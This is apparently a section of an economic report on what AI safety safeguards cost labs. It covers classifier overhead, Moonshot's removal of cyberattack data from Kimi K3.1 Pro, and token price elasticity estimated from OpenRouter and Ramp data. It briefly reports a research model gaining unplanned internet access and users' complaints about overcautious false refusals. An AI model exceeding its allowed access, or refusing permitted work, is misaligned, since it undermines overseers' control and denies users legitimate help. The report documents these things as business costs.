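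Version 5.2, released in November, kept the strong cyber and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations with legitimate work in those fields to the company's verification programmes, which it had recently expanded.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Classifiers are of little use on an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can leave them out. Moonshot AI instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

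Leaving knowledge out of a model's training adds nothing to the cost of a request and requires no identity checks or stored prompts. But every customer loses the abilities that depend on that knowledge, and the lab can't make an exception for a verified security team, as it could by turning off a classifier.

Kimi appears to have lost little commercially. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi led all open-weight models on a general index of progress in early December. The safety gain also looks limited. Kimi's predecessor had scored 33 percent on the hacking test, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement it would have made without the removal.

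### Pauses and staged releases

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's new rules: frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in August that covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

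A pause in training doesn't interrupt sales of existing models, so the direct cost is idle computing. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day. A lab with that budget would waste about $590 million if it left all that computing idle for 11 days. The real cost would probably be much lower, since the lab could use the processors for other research or to serve customers.

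The lost time may matter more. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with 5.1 after about 12 weeks, and 5.1 with 5.2 after about 10. If a pause delays the next version by 11 days and rivals don't wait, the lab competes with its old version for about a seventh longer than planned. The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were nearly as long as the time between one version and the next.

Customers who already depend on a model suffer more when they lose access to it. While Fable 5 was unavailable in June under a US government order, about 100 cybersecurity leaders called for the order to be reversed, Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2. Because the government ordered the withdrawal, it provides little evidence of how customers judge a lab's own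 safeguards, but it does suggest how quickly they look at alternatives.

### What false refusals cost in sales

There is little evidence on lost sales. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla gave no figures, and people who use a routing service can switch more easily than most customers. Anthropic is also growing too fast for such a loss to be visible in its total sales.

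Anthropic's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. It loosened the safeguards twice within three months of launch, and it presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic had said from the start that it planned to narrow the safeguards, so commercial pressure doesn't fully explain the changes. But it evidently considered the complaints serious enough to address in a product launch.

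### Which overheads engineering can reduce

Screening now costs so little that other price changes hide it. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less per token than Fable 5.1 and produces answers up to 30 percent faster, with the safeguards still in place. Fable's classifiers cover more subjects than those in the January paper and may account for more than 0.8 percent of the cost of serving, but few customers would notice even several times that figure.

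Engineers can also reduce false alarms on basic questions, as the August update showed. False alarms on professional work are harder to reduce, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A more precise classifier would block a company doing similar work today more often, because it would more reliably recognise the request as potentially dangerous.

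The lab has to verify that company's identity before letting it through, which takes time. In June Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants, but it offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States.

More capable models can also undo some of the progress. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks. Its classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more often than Opus 5's. A bank that uses AI to write emails can expect fewer blocks each year, but a drug developer or penetration-testing firm may face new ones whenever a stronger model comes out, and will then have to wait for the lab to narrow its safeguards or approve the firm's application.

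## How price-sensitive are buyers of model tokens?

Labs seldom change the price of a closed model after release, so researchers get few chances to see how buyers react. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models on OpenRouter changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks, weighted by usage, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. Studies of price sensitivity therefore rely on open-weight models, averages over groups of models, or occasional discounts.

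Estimates of price elasticity range from nearly zero to about 1.9. Some of that spread comes from weak data, and the rest from differences in how broadly the studies define the product.

### Why a simple comparison of prices misleads

The simplest test is whether cheaper models get more use. Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (*State of AI*, 2026) plotted usage against price for models on OpenRouter and found an almost flat line. A model that cost 10 percent less had 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, which would be an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price and that closed labs have pricing power for important work.

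The flat line between price and usage is poor evidence about price sensitivity, because better models cost more and also attract more users. In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94 per million tokens and Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, cost about 5 cents. Sonnet was 37 times as expensive and had roughly 8,500 times the usage. Quality raises usage while price lowers it, and the line shows only their combined effect.

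### The same model from different hosts

Demirer and colleagues controlled for model quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. If one host cuts its price and gains sales from the others, the model's quality can't be the reason.

The data consist of 32,539 daily observations, each recording how many tokens of one model a single host served. The regression relates the logarithm of tokens to the logarithm of price, controlling for speed, delay and the length of text the host accepted, so the coefficient on price is the elasticity.

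| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on that date, and each host's lasting advantages in serving it | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate still mixes the effects of price and quality, so it is too low. Demirer and colleagues prefer the last one, which uses only changes in a host's price relative to other hosts of the same model on the same day. That estimate is just above one, but its standard error gives a plausible range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could easily be just below one.

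Even a price elasticity of 1.5 would be surprisingly low for identical products, and hosts sometimes charged very different prices for the same model. But hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and many customers probably never compare hosts.

Some of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's routing software rather than from customers. Customers can name a host or leave the choice to the software, which takes price into account. When a host cuts its price, the software may send it more requests without any customer deciding to switch, which would make customers look more price-sensitive than they are.

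On the other hand, the estimate covers only quick reactions. When tokens get cheaper, a firm might take months to decide to automate another task. Demirer and colleagues expect larger effects over longer periods and point to the huge growth in usage as prices fell from year to year.

The main problem with applying this estimate to a closed lab, though, is that the lab's customers never face the decision it describes. No independent host can undercut Anthropic on Claude. A customer who wants to pay less has to accept a different model, and the 1.11 figure doesn't measure how many would. Demirer and colleagues called the elasticities preliminary in their working paper and left them out when they summarised the work for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

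The same regression gives a rough estimate of how delay affects demand, which matters for safeguards that hold up an answer. In the preferred version, a 10 percent longer wait for the first token went with 1.3 percent fewer tokens, about the same loss as from a 1.2 percent price rise. The version that holds only the date and the model constant gives a loss of 3.1 percent, equivalent to a 2.9 percent price rise. A safety check that added 50 milliseconds to a half-second wait would lengthen it by 10 percent, a small but noticeable burden. The true effect may be larger, because popular hosts slow down when busy, which makes delay look less harmful to sales than it is.

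### Moving from one lab to another

Lisk studied the question that closed labs care about, using 27 weeks of OpenRouter data on 53 models, from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly moved, so changes over time made up only 0.02 percent of the variation in prices, and differences between models made up the rest. Lisk therefore sorted each supplier's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and used the average price customers paid in each tier, which raised the share from changes over time to 23 percent.

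The average price in a tier can change even when no lab changes its prices. Suppose a tier has a $10 model and a $4 model with equal usage, so the average price is $7. If customers move until the cheaper model has three-quarters of the usage, the average drops to $5.50. A naive analysis would treat this drop as the cause of the shift in demand, when it was the result.

Lisk dealt with this by using only the part of each price movement predicted by the number and quality of other models, which shouldn't depend on sudden swings in demand for the tier itself. When Lisk excluded the weeks in which a tier gained or lost a model, the elasticity moved only from 0.78 to 0.84.

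The statistical method is a nested logit. In an ordinary logit, each customer chooses the product with the best combination of quality, price and personal taste, and customers who leave a product spread across the others in proportion to their market shares. Under an ordinary logit, if Claude became more expensive, a popular open-weight model would gain more of Claude's customers than a smaller closed rival would, simply because its market share was larger.

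A nested logit sorts products into groups, called nests, and allows customers who leave one product to favour others in the same nest. Lisk put open models in one nest and closed models in the other. Lisk estimated customers' tendency to stay within their nest at 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 gives the ordinary logit and values close to 1 mean almost nobody leaves their nest.

Among the ten largest products, raising one product's price by 10 percent increased sales of another in the same nest by an average of about 1.3 percent, and sales of a product in the other nest by less than 0.1 percent. Substitution was about 15 times as strong within a nest as across nests, with a plausible range of 10 to 49 times. The bank that turned down a 90 percent discount on an open-weight model but might switch to a second frontier lab would be a typical customer in this market.

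The elasticity of 0.78 is much less certain than the ratio because it depends on the size of the whole market, which Lisk assumed was twice OpenRouter's volume.

| Assumed market, as a multiple of OpenRouter's volume | Own-price elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 1.21 |
| 3 | Demand rises with price, so the method has failed |

The real market is far bigger than any of these. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu estimate in *AI Premium* (2026) that OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's monthly token consumption, which would make the world market about 50 times OpenRouter's volume. A market definition needn't include every token in the world, but there is no strong reason to stop at twice OpenRouter's volume. Because the assumed market also grows in step with OpenRouter, the method can't be used to tell whether lower prices bring in more buyers overall.

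### Customers who pay six times as much

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at about six times the price of open ones. Open models scored roughly 90 percent as high on a test of PhD-level science questions. Customers sometimes preferred a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on the benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had far more usage than Qwen 235B, which beat it on both price and performance.

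Nagle and Yue calculated that spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70 percent if every customer with a better alternative switched to it. They suggested several reasons why customers hadn't. Benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability and safety. Firms may have tuned their prompts to one model, or may want an established supplier they can hold responsible. Some buyers may not know about better alternatives, and others wrongly believe, for example, that foreign operatives could intercept their queries to a Chinese model running on their own machines.

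The study couldn't separate these causes, but the difference matters to a lab considering a costly safeguard. Customers who pay for reliability will probably keep paying as long as the closed model is more reliable, while those who pay because they haven't looked at the alternatives might start looking when their bill goes up.

However, a sixfold price gap doesn't measure elasticity, because it doesn't show how many customers would leave if the price rose. Suppose one customer would pay up to seven times the price of an open model for Claude, and another up to 6.2 times. Both buy Claude when it costs six times as much. If Anthropic raises its price by 10 percent, to 6.6 times the open model's price, only the second customer leaves.

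The 80 percent share is also out of date. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported in 2026 that, among models he could classify, open-weight models had reached 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. According to Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, much of the shift happened in the months after March, when Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of usage to more than half.

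If open models still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, a 69 percent share of tokens would earn about 27 percent of revenue, so closed labs may have lost a much smaller share of revenue than of tokens. Some of the growth may also be new work that was never given to closed models. But Lisk's data end in February, and the barrier between open and closed models may have weakened since then.

### The GPT-5.6 sale

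Large changes in the price of closed models are rare, but one happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter.

On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the cuts to savings from making the models cheaper to run. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cites pressure from cheap Chinese models and customers who had become much more interested in price. With both reductions, Terra cost 60 percent less on OpenRouter than at launch, and Luna 90 percent less. Sol's price stayed the same.

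OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily usage before and during the sale:

| Version | Discount from 30 July | Daily tokens, as a multiple of earlier usage | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 | – |

The elasticities in the last column require a short calculation. Dividing one percentage by the other doesn't work for changes this large: Terra's 460 percent increase divided by its 60 percent discount gives an absurd 7.7. The usual solution is to assume that elasticity stays constant all the way down. Cutting the price to 40 percent of its old level then multiplies sales by 2.5 to the power e, where e is the elasticity. For Terra,

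e = ln 5.6 / ln 2.5 = 1.72 / 0.92 = 1.9.

For Luna, at a tenth of its old price, e = ln 13.8 / ln 10 = 2.62 / 2.30 = 1.1.

Two corrections change the elasticities only slightly, to about 1.8 and 1.2. Sol's usage grew by 11 percent without a discount, so usage of Terra and Luna might have grown by that much anyway. The discount was also only 50 percent for the first three days.

At these elasticities, customers spent roughly 2.2 times as much on Terra and 1.4 times as much on Luna, even though each token cost less. This is the Jevons paradox of the title, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and its use grows so much that total spending on it rises.

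Luna's lower elasticity suggests that further discounts matter less once a model is very cheap. If its elasticity had been 1.9, usage would have risen almost 80-fold. At 10 cents per million input tokens, price may no longer limit how much a firm uses. Luna's elasticity may also be lower because the model attracts different customers.

### Why the sale overstates the risk of a price rise

The two versions were only 18 days old when the sale began, and customers were still trying them out. OpenRouter's "before" period starts on 8 July, one day before launch, when nobody could use them. Usage of a new model often grows quickly in its first weeks, so the "before" average was probably low for that reason alone. Sol is a useful check because it launched on the same day, but as the most capable version it may attract customers at a different pace.

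Terra and Luna also started small, with 0.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between them. Nearly everyone on the marketplace was a potential new customer, so a few large customers could multiply the two models' usage several times over. A lab that raises its price can lose only the customers it already has. A model with a quarter of the marketplace couldn't grow 5.6-fold by taking tokens from rivals, even if its customers were just as sensitive to price.

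Some of the new usage may also have come from OpenAI's existing customers. A firm that normally bought directly from OpenAI could get half off by sending its requests through OpenRouter. OpenRouter would record a new customer, but OpenAI's total sales would stay the same.

Competitors also lost less than their drop in share suggests. Terra and Luna gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's tokens during the sale. Other labs lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain in share came from competitors. But most competitors' usage grew, with Anthropic an exception. If competitors had served 93 of 100 tokens before the sale and 94 of 107 during it, their share would have dropped by 5 points even though they served more tokens.

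Something similar happened when xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. The company subsidised the model heavily, and the coding app Roo Code offered it free. The model took a large share of OpenRouter within a week, but Demirer and colleagues saw no change in the trends of the other leading models. Very cheap tokens seem to attract a lot of work that customers wouldn't otherwise have paid a model to do. A safeguard that raises the price of existing work by a few percent wouldn't drive away work on the same scale.

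Sol later got its own discount of 50 percent, starting on 17 August, and its usage jumped immediately. This makes it less likely that the earlier surge was only the growth of new models. On 21 August OpenAI also lowered Sol's list price, according to *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price* (Zheng, 2026), a notice from Vercel, which runs a rival gateway and offered the same discount.

### What happened when prices went up

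Terra and Luna doubled in price overnight on OpenRouter when the first sale, a half-price offer, ended after 14 August. OpenAI's list-price cuts stayed in place.

More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the sale. In the six days after it ended, about 32 percent of them used either version again, and 18 percent used at least as much per day as they had during the sale. The true losses were probably smaller than this suggests, because someone who needs a model only every other week would count as lost.

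In total, however, customers bought 38 percent more Terra and Luna tokens per day after the sale than during it. In a later post, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Many small customers apparently came for the discount and left, while a few large ones had started using the models seriously and hardly cared that the price had doubled.

Average usage was higher after the price doubled, probably because usage had grown throughout the sale, which left the sale's average below its final level. Six days are also too few to draw much from. But if these customers had an elasticity of 1.9, doubling the price should have cut usage by about 73 percent, and a new model would have to grow extraordinarily fast to offset a drop that large.

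OpenAI doubled the price of its flagship model in late April 2026, when it launched GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, up from $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, followed OpenRouter customers whose most-used model was GPT-5.4 before the launch and GPT-5.5 afterwards.

Customers' average cost per million tokens rose by 49 to 92 percent with GPT-5.5, depending on prompt length. For prompts above 10,000 tokens, its answers were 19 to 34 percent shorter, which offset part of the price increase because output tokens cost more than input tokens. Customers with very short prompts got no such saving and paid nearly the full increase.

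So some buyers accepted a price increase much larger than any likely safety overhead. But they got a better model in return, whereas a safeguard usually gives the customer nothing extra. Summerville looked only at customers who switched, not those who stayed with GPT-5.4 or went to another lab, so the comparison can't be used to estimate elasticity. It also covered only four days after launch, when some customers may have been testing the new model before deciding.

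OpenAI's later prices add a little evidence. OpenAI listed Sol at the same $5 and $30 until 21 August, then cut the price to $4 and $20. It had charged the higher price for its leading model for about four months, and even after the cut Sol cost more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI evidently didn't lose enough customers to have to reverse the increase at once, though the cut suggests it couldn't ignore price for long.

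### How unusual are OpenRouter's customers?

Almost all of this evidence comes from one marketplace, OpenRouter, whose share of the market is small. Nagle and Yue estimate its 2025 share at between 0.3 and 1.06 percent, depending on how they measured it, and Borri and colleagues report 2 percent for 2026.

OpenRouter's customers are probably the quickest to switch. A developer who has connected an app to OpenRouter can try another lab's model without opening a new account or writing new integration code. OpenRouter lists models' prices and speeds, and customers pay with credits instead of committing to a minimum spend.

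OpenRouter's customers pay a 5.5 percent fee when they buy credits. A firm that wanted only Claude could avoid the fee by buying directly from Anthropic, so the firms that stay presumably value being able to change models. Even the most loyal groups of users that Aubakirova and colleagues found, early adopters of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had shrunk by about 60 percent by the fifth month.

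YipitData, a market research firm, found that OpenRouter's customers moved to cheaper models far faster than other types of customers did. The average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by about 15 percent in the first three months of 2026.

OpenRouter's elasticities are more useful as an upper limit than as an average. Lisk's usable estimates, from about 0.8 to 1.2, are the most relevant to a closed lab because they cover customers who move between labs. If those customers are unusually mobile, a typical business is probably less price-sensitive, at least within a few months. A safeguard that raised the price by 1 percent would then reduce a lab's sales by about 1 percent at most.

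The same reasoning doesn't extend to burdens such as data retention, because organisations with strict security requirements often contract directly with a lab and so don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

### What larger customers do

Data from big cloud companies would help, but there is less of it. Demirer and colleagues also studied business customers of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but didn't estimate a price elasticity for them. Microsoft charged the same prices for OpenAI's models as OpenAI did, so there were no competing hosts to compare.

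Azure's customers could switch models quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular older models dropped immediately and steeply. But those firms were moving to a better model from the same supplier, and only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure at the time. Most firms concentrated nearly all their usage on one model, even when they had tried several.

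More recent figures come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. In August, the top 1 percent of spenders, who account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent.

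Part of the fall in price in the August figures came from customers switching to cheaper models. Ramp measures the average price firms paid, which falls when they choose a cheaper model, and the share of usage going to frontier models dropped from about 53 percent to 45 percent within roughly a month. Large customers' spending should have held steady or grown if lower prices had caused them to buy much more, so its decline might suggest an elasticity below 1, but the switch to cheaper models makes that inference less certain.

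In August 2026, many of the biggest spenders seem to have moved their easier tasks to cheaper models within weeks, despite their contracts and security reviews. That would make large businesses more sensitive to cost than their total token use suggests.

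## Will buyers pay for the frontier, or settle for a good-enough model?

Businesses bought surprisingly little of Fable 5, although it was the strongest model on general sale. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* covers purchases by customers of Ramp, a corporate-spending company, in the month after Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July 2026. The model accounted for 6 percent of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23 percent of their spending on its models.

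Those shares make Fable look weaker than it was. In July it brought in about 75 percent as much money as Sol. Together, the figures imply that Ramp's customers spent about 1.5 times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's, so Fable had a small share of a larger total. Sol, OpenAI's best model, cost slightly less per token than the company's average, so customers could use it without paying extra, while Fable, Anthropic's best, cost nearly twice its maker's average.

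The largest share of the money spent on Claude went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reproduced Ramp's breakdown for July, of which these are the six largest entries:

| Model | Share of spending, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
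| Opus 5 | 3.5% |

The Claude models on the full list add up to only 63 percent, so the percentages are probably shares of spending on all labs' models. If so, Fable took about 13 percent of spending on Claude, close to the 11.4 percent in the other calculation.

Opus 5 is low on the list because it went on sale on 24 July, so its total covers only eight days. Per day on sale, it brought in about 1.7 times as much as Fable. The cheaper model seems to have overtaken Fable almost immediately, although some of that early spending may have come from firms trying it out. A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

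The token figures come from firms that use Ramp's software for managing AI spending. These firms are more technical than Ramp's usual sample. Ramp Economics Lab expected Fable's share to be even lower among ordinary businesses.

### Price, safeguards or the June withdrawal?

Ramp Economics Lab blamed the price and concluded that Fable had shown the upper limit of what businesses would pay for AI. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* gave the same explanation, based on Financial Times reporting. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and cheaper models could do most of what companies needed. But Gizmodo also reported that users complained within hours of the launch that oversensitive safeguards made the model nearly unusable. Neither article measured how much each cause mattered.

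Price could explain the whole gap between Fable and Sol. Fable cost about twice as much per token and brought in 75 percent as much money, so it sold a little under 40 percent as many tokens. An equally good model at twice the price should sell about 47 percent as many tokens at an elasticity of 1.1 and 27 percent at 1.9, and Fable falls between those figures.

However, Fable was the better model, so it should have done better than an equal one at the same price. Either buyers put little value on the extra quality, or something else offset it, possibly Fable's safeguards or the software many firms had already built around OpenAI's models.

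Fallbacks can't have directly reduced the figures by much. Anthropic said they occurred in less than 5 percent of sessions. Even if Ramp counted all those sessions as use of Opus 4.8, Fable's share of Anthropic spending without fallbacks would have been 12 percent instead of 11.4 percent. The indirect effect could be larger, because a customer who runs into a few blocks may stop using the model.

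Biologists, who were blocked most, probably had little effect on Ramp's totals. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) describes the top 1 percent of spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Those firms would have been more likely to run into the cyber classifiers, or to object to Anthropic keeping their prompts.

The retention rule should affect usage differently from a high price. A firm that finds Fable expensive will still use it for a few of its hardest tasks, but a firm that can't let Anthropic keep its prompts won't use it at all. Ramp's software records token use by firm and by day, so Ramp could count how many of Anthropic's customers bought no Fable tokens, though that count would include some that hadn't tried Fable for reasons unrelated to the rule. Comparing firms that have zero-data-retention contracts with similar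 firms that don't would be more convincing, but Ramp publishes only totals.

The June withdrawal may also have hurt Fable's share, since a firm that had moved its work to Opus 4.8 had to decide whether moving back was worth the trouble. Sol went on sale eight days after Fable returned, so lack of time on the market doesn't explain the gap between them. If the withdrawal was the main problem, Fable's share should have recovered over the following weeks, provided no better alternative appeared, but Opus 5 came out after three weeks.

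It is also hard to tell why a firm chose Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute, over Fable. The firm got a lower price, fewer blocked requests, the option of zero data retention and a model that had stayed on sale throughout June, and any or all of these could explain its choice.

The August change was a cleaner test because Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent and left the retention rule in place. If use of Fable then rose faster among hospitals and medical schools than among other customers, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much use the blocks had prevented. Fable 5.1 doesn't allow the same comparison, because Anthropic changed costs, safeguards and privacy terms together.

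The spending data therefore measure the appeal of the whole package of quality, price and restrictions, not the effect of the safeguards alone. That package appealed to only a minority of buyers, which matters for a lab that plans to put its heaviest safeguards on its most expensive model.

### What businesses bought from September to December

Many firms settled for cheaper models as company policy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported in September that businesses were setting company-wide defaults that steered staff away from frontier models because standard models were still very good and cost less. Most of the growth in volume came from models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet line. By setting a default, one manager can switch thousands of employees to a cheaper model, and most of them will never change the setting back.

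SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report, reported that spending grew 1.5 percent over August and September, after 42 percent in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut some of their prices roughly in half. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) likewise reported that spending by the heaviest users had peaked in July. Ramp suggested that some of August's drop occurred because many engineers were on holiday, but the slowdown continued after the holidays.

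According to Kharazian, spending reached a new high in October, but only 1.65 percent above September's. The average price of a million tokens had fallen 21 percent in a month, so firms must have bought over a quarter more tokens for about the same money. Spending by the top 1 percent grew 9 percent, to a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median firm.

The share of spending that went to frontier models recovered slightly, from 67.7 percent in September to 69.5 percent in October. This doesn't mean that buyers had started to favor Fable. Ramp's frontier category also includes Opus, Sol and OpenAI's newer Astra, so a customer who switches from Fable to the cheaper Opus still counts as a frontier customer.

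The same models had only 45 percent of tokens in early September. If the two figures are comparable, frontier tokens cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average. Businesses sent most of their work to good-enough models but spent most of their money on frontier models, so a lab can lose more revenue when customers move a small amount of frontier work elsewhere than when they move a large amount of routine work.

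Kharazian's October figures don't separate Fable 5.1 from the other frontier models. Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November, and at the start of December Ramp had not yet published an index covering November, so it is too early to say whether lighter safeguards and a 20 percent price cut have helped.

Fable's closest competitor may still be another Claude model. Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Fable 5.2's price fell by 20 percent, so unless it also needs far fewer tokens per task, it is now more expensive relative to Opus than before.

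### Which work needs the best model

Demand for the very best models was limited well before Fable. Demirer and colleagues matched the tokens sold on OpenRouter to the benchmark scores of the models that produced them, and found that in December 2025 at least 90% of tokens came from models that scored well below the best on sale. Demand on Microsoft's Azure was not concentrated at the frontier either, so the pattern isn't limited to the start-ups that use OpenRouter.

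The benchmark index covered about 87 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues point out that it has no natural unit, so a ten-point gap near the top may matter more or less to a buyer than a ten-point gap near the bottom. But the ranking is enough to show that most buyers passed over better models they could have used by changing a single setting.

How far below the frontier buyers went depended on the work. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, because a slightly better model may finish a task that a weaker one gets wrong. People using models for translation or role-play, where the model plays a character in a story, chose much weaker ones. If a weaker model already translates well, a translator gains nothing from a stronger model's ability to find flaws in an operating system.

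Programming also accounts for most business spending. Kharazian found that engineering teams made up 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects this kind of work to go to faster, cheaper models. The bank that answers 120,000 emails a day does this kind of work, so it might never buy the frontier model, and safeguards on that model would then add nothing to its costs.

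If AI spreads mainly through work of this kind, frontier models will bring in a shrinking share of labs' revenue, so their safeguards will affect a smaller share of it. Most of the remaining frontier customers will be programmers, who pay more for quality than any other customers and are the first to notice when a rival's model is better.

### How fast a model loses customers once overtaken

A frontier model's position erodes within weeks. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the revenue of individual model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability among those available at its release, and 62 versions qualified.

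The median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks, and 96 percent in a year. These periods start four weeks after launch, to leave customers time to connect the model. The models hadn't changed, and their prices had hardly moved.

The speed again depended on the work. These estimates come from each version's share of tokens within a category:

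| Use | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks |
| Role-play | 7 months |
| Translation | No measurable decline |

Newer models from other labs took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely one assumes they substitute for each other. The earlier finding that new Sonnet models mainly took demand from older Sonnets concerned the weeks around a launch, while Zhang and colleagues followed versions for a year. They saw the same short-run pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release.

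The evidence that rivals cause the decline is less direct than the evidence that the decline occurs. A model's share fell by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, and by about 21 percent in the rare periods with no such release nearby. Rivals arrived so often that a model was nearly always losing customers to an earlier one, so comparing these periods reveals very little about the cause. Zhang and colleagues instead worked out which models gained the share that others lost.

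A lab that falls behind misses the market's growth, but its own revenue may not fall much. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than before.

OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have tested a model thoroughly to replace it more slowly. But a lab may switch all users of its own chat app to a new version on the day of release.

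### How much overhead a lead can cover

Customers compare a safeguarded model with the next best one they can get, so a lab that is ahead can impose some safety overhead and still offer the better product.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead is about 3.5 points. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the typical frontier version kept 4 percent of its share over a year in which the frontier rose 14 points. If each point of lost ground removes the same fraction of the remaining share, that fraction is about a fifth (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04).

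By the same reasoning, a model 3.5 points ahead of its rivals should have about 2.2 times the share it would have if it were level with them. Multiplying its price by 2.2 to the power 1/e, where e is the elasticity, would cancel this advantage. The table uses the elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1 from the earlier examples.

| Lead | Index points | Extra share at the same price | Price rise that cancels the lead, e = 1.9 | Price rise that cancels the lead, e = 1.1 |
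|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 13% | 7% | 12% |
| One month | 1.2 | 31% | 15% | 28% |
| Three months | 3.5 | 124% | 53% | 108% |

The computing cost of screening is tiny on this scale. The older classifiers, at 9.6 percent of the price in the worked example, would use up a lead of about two or three weeks, and the newer ones would use up less than a day.

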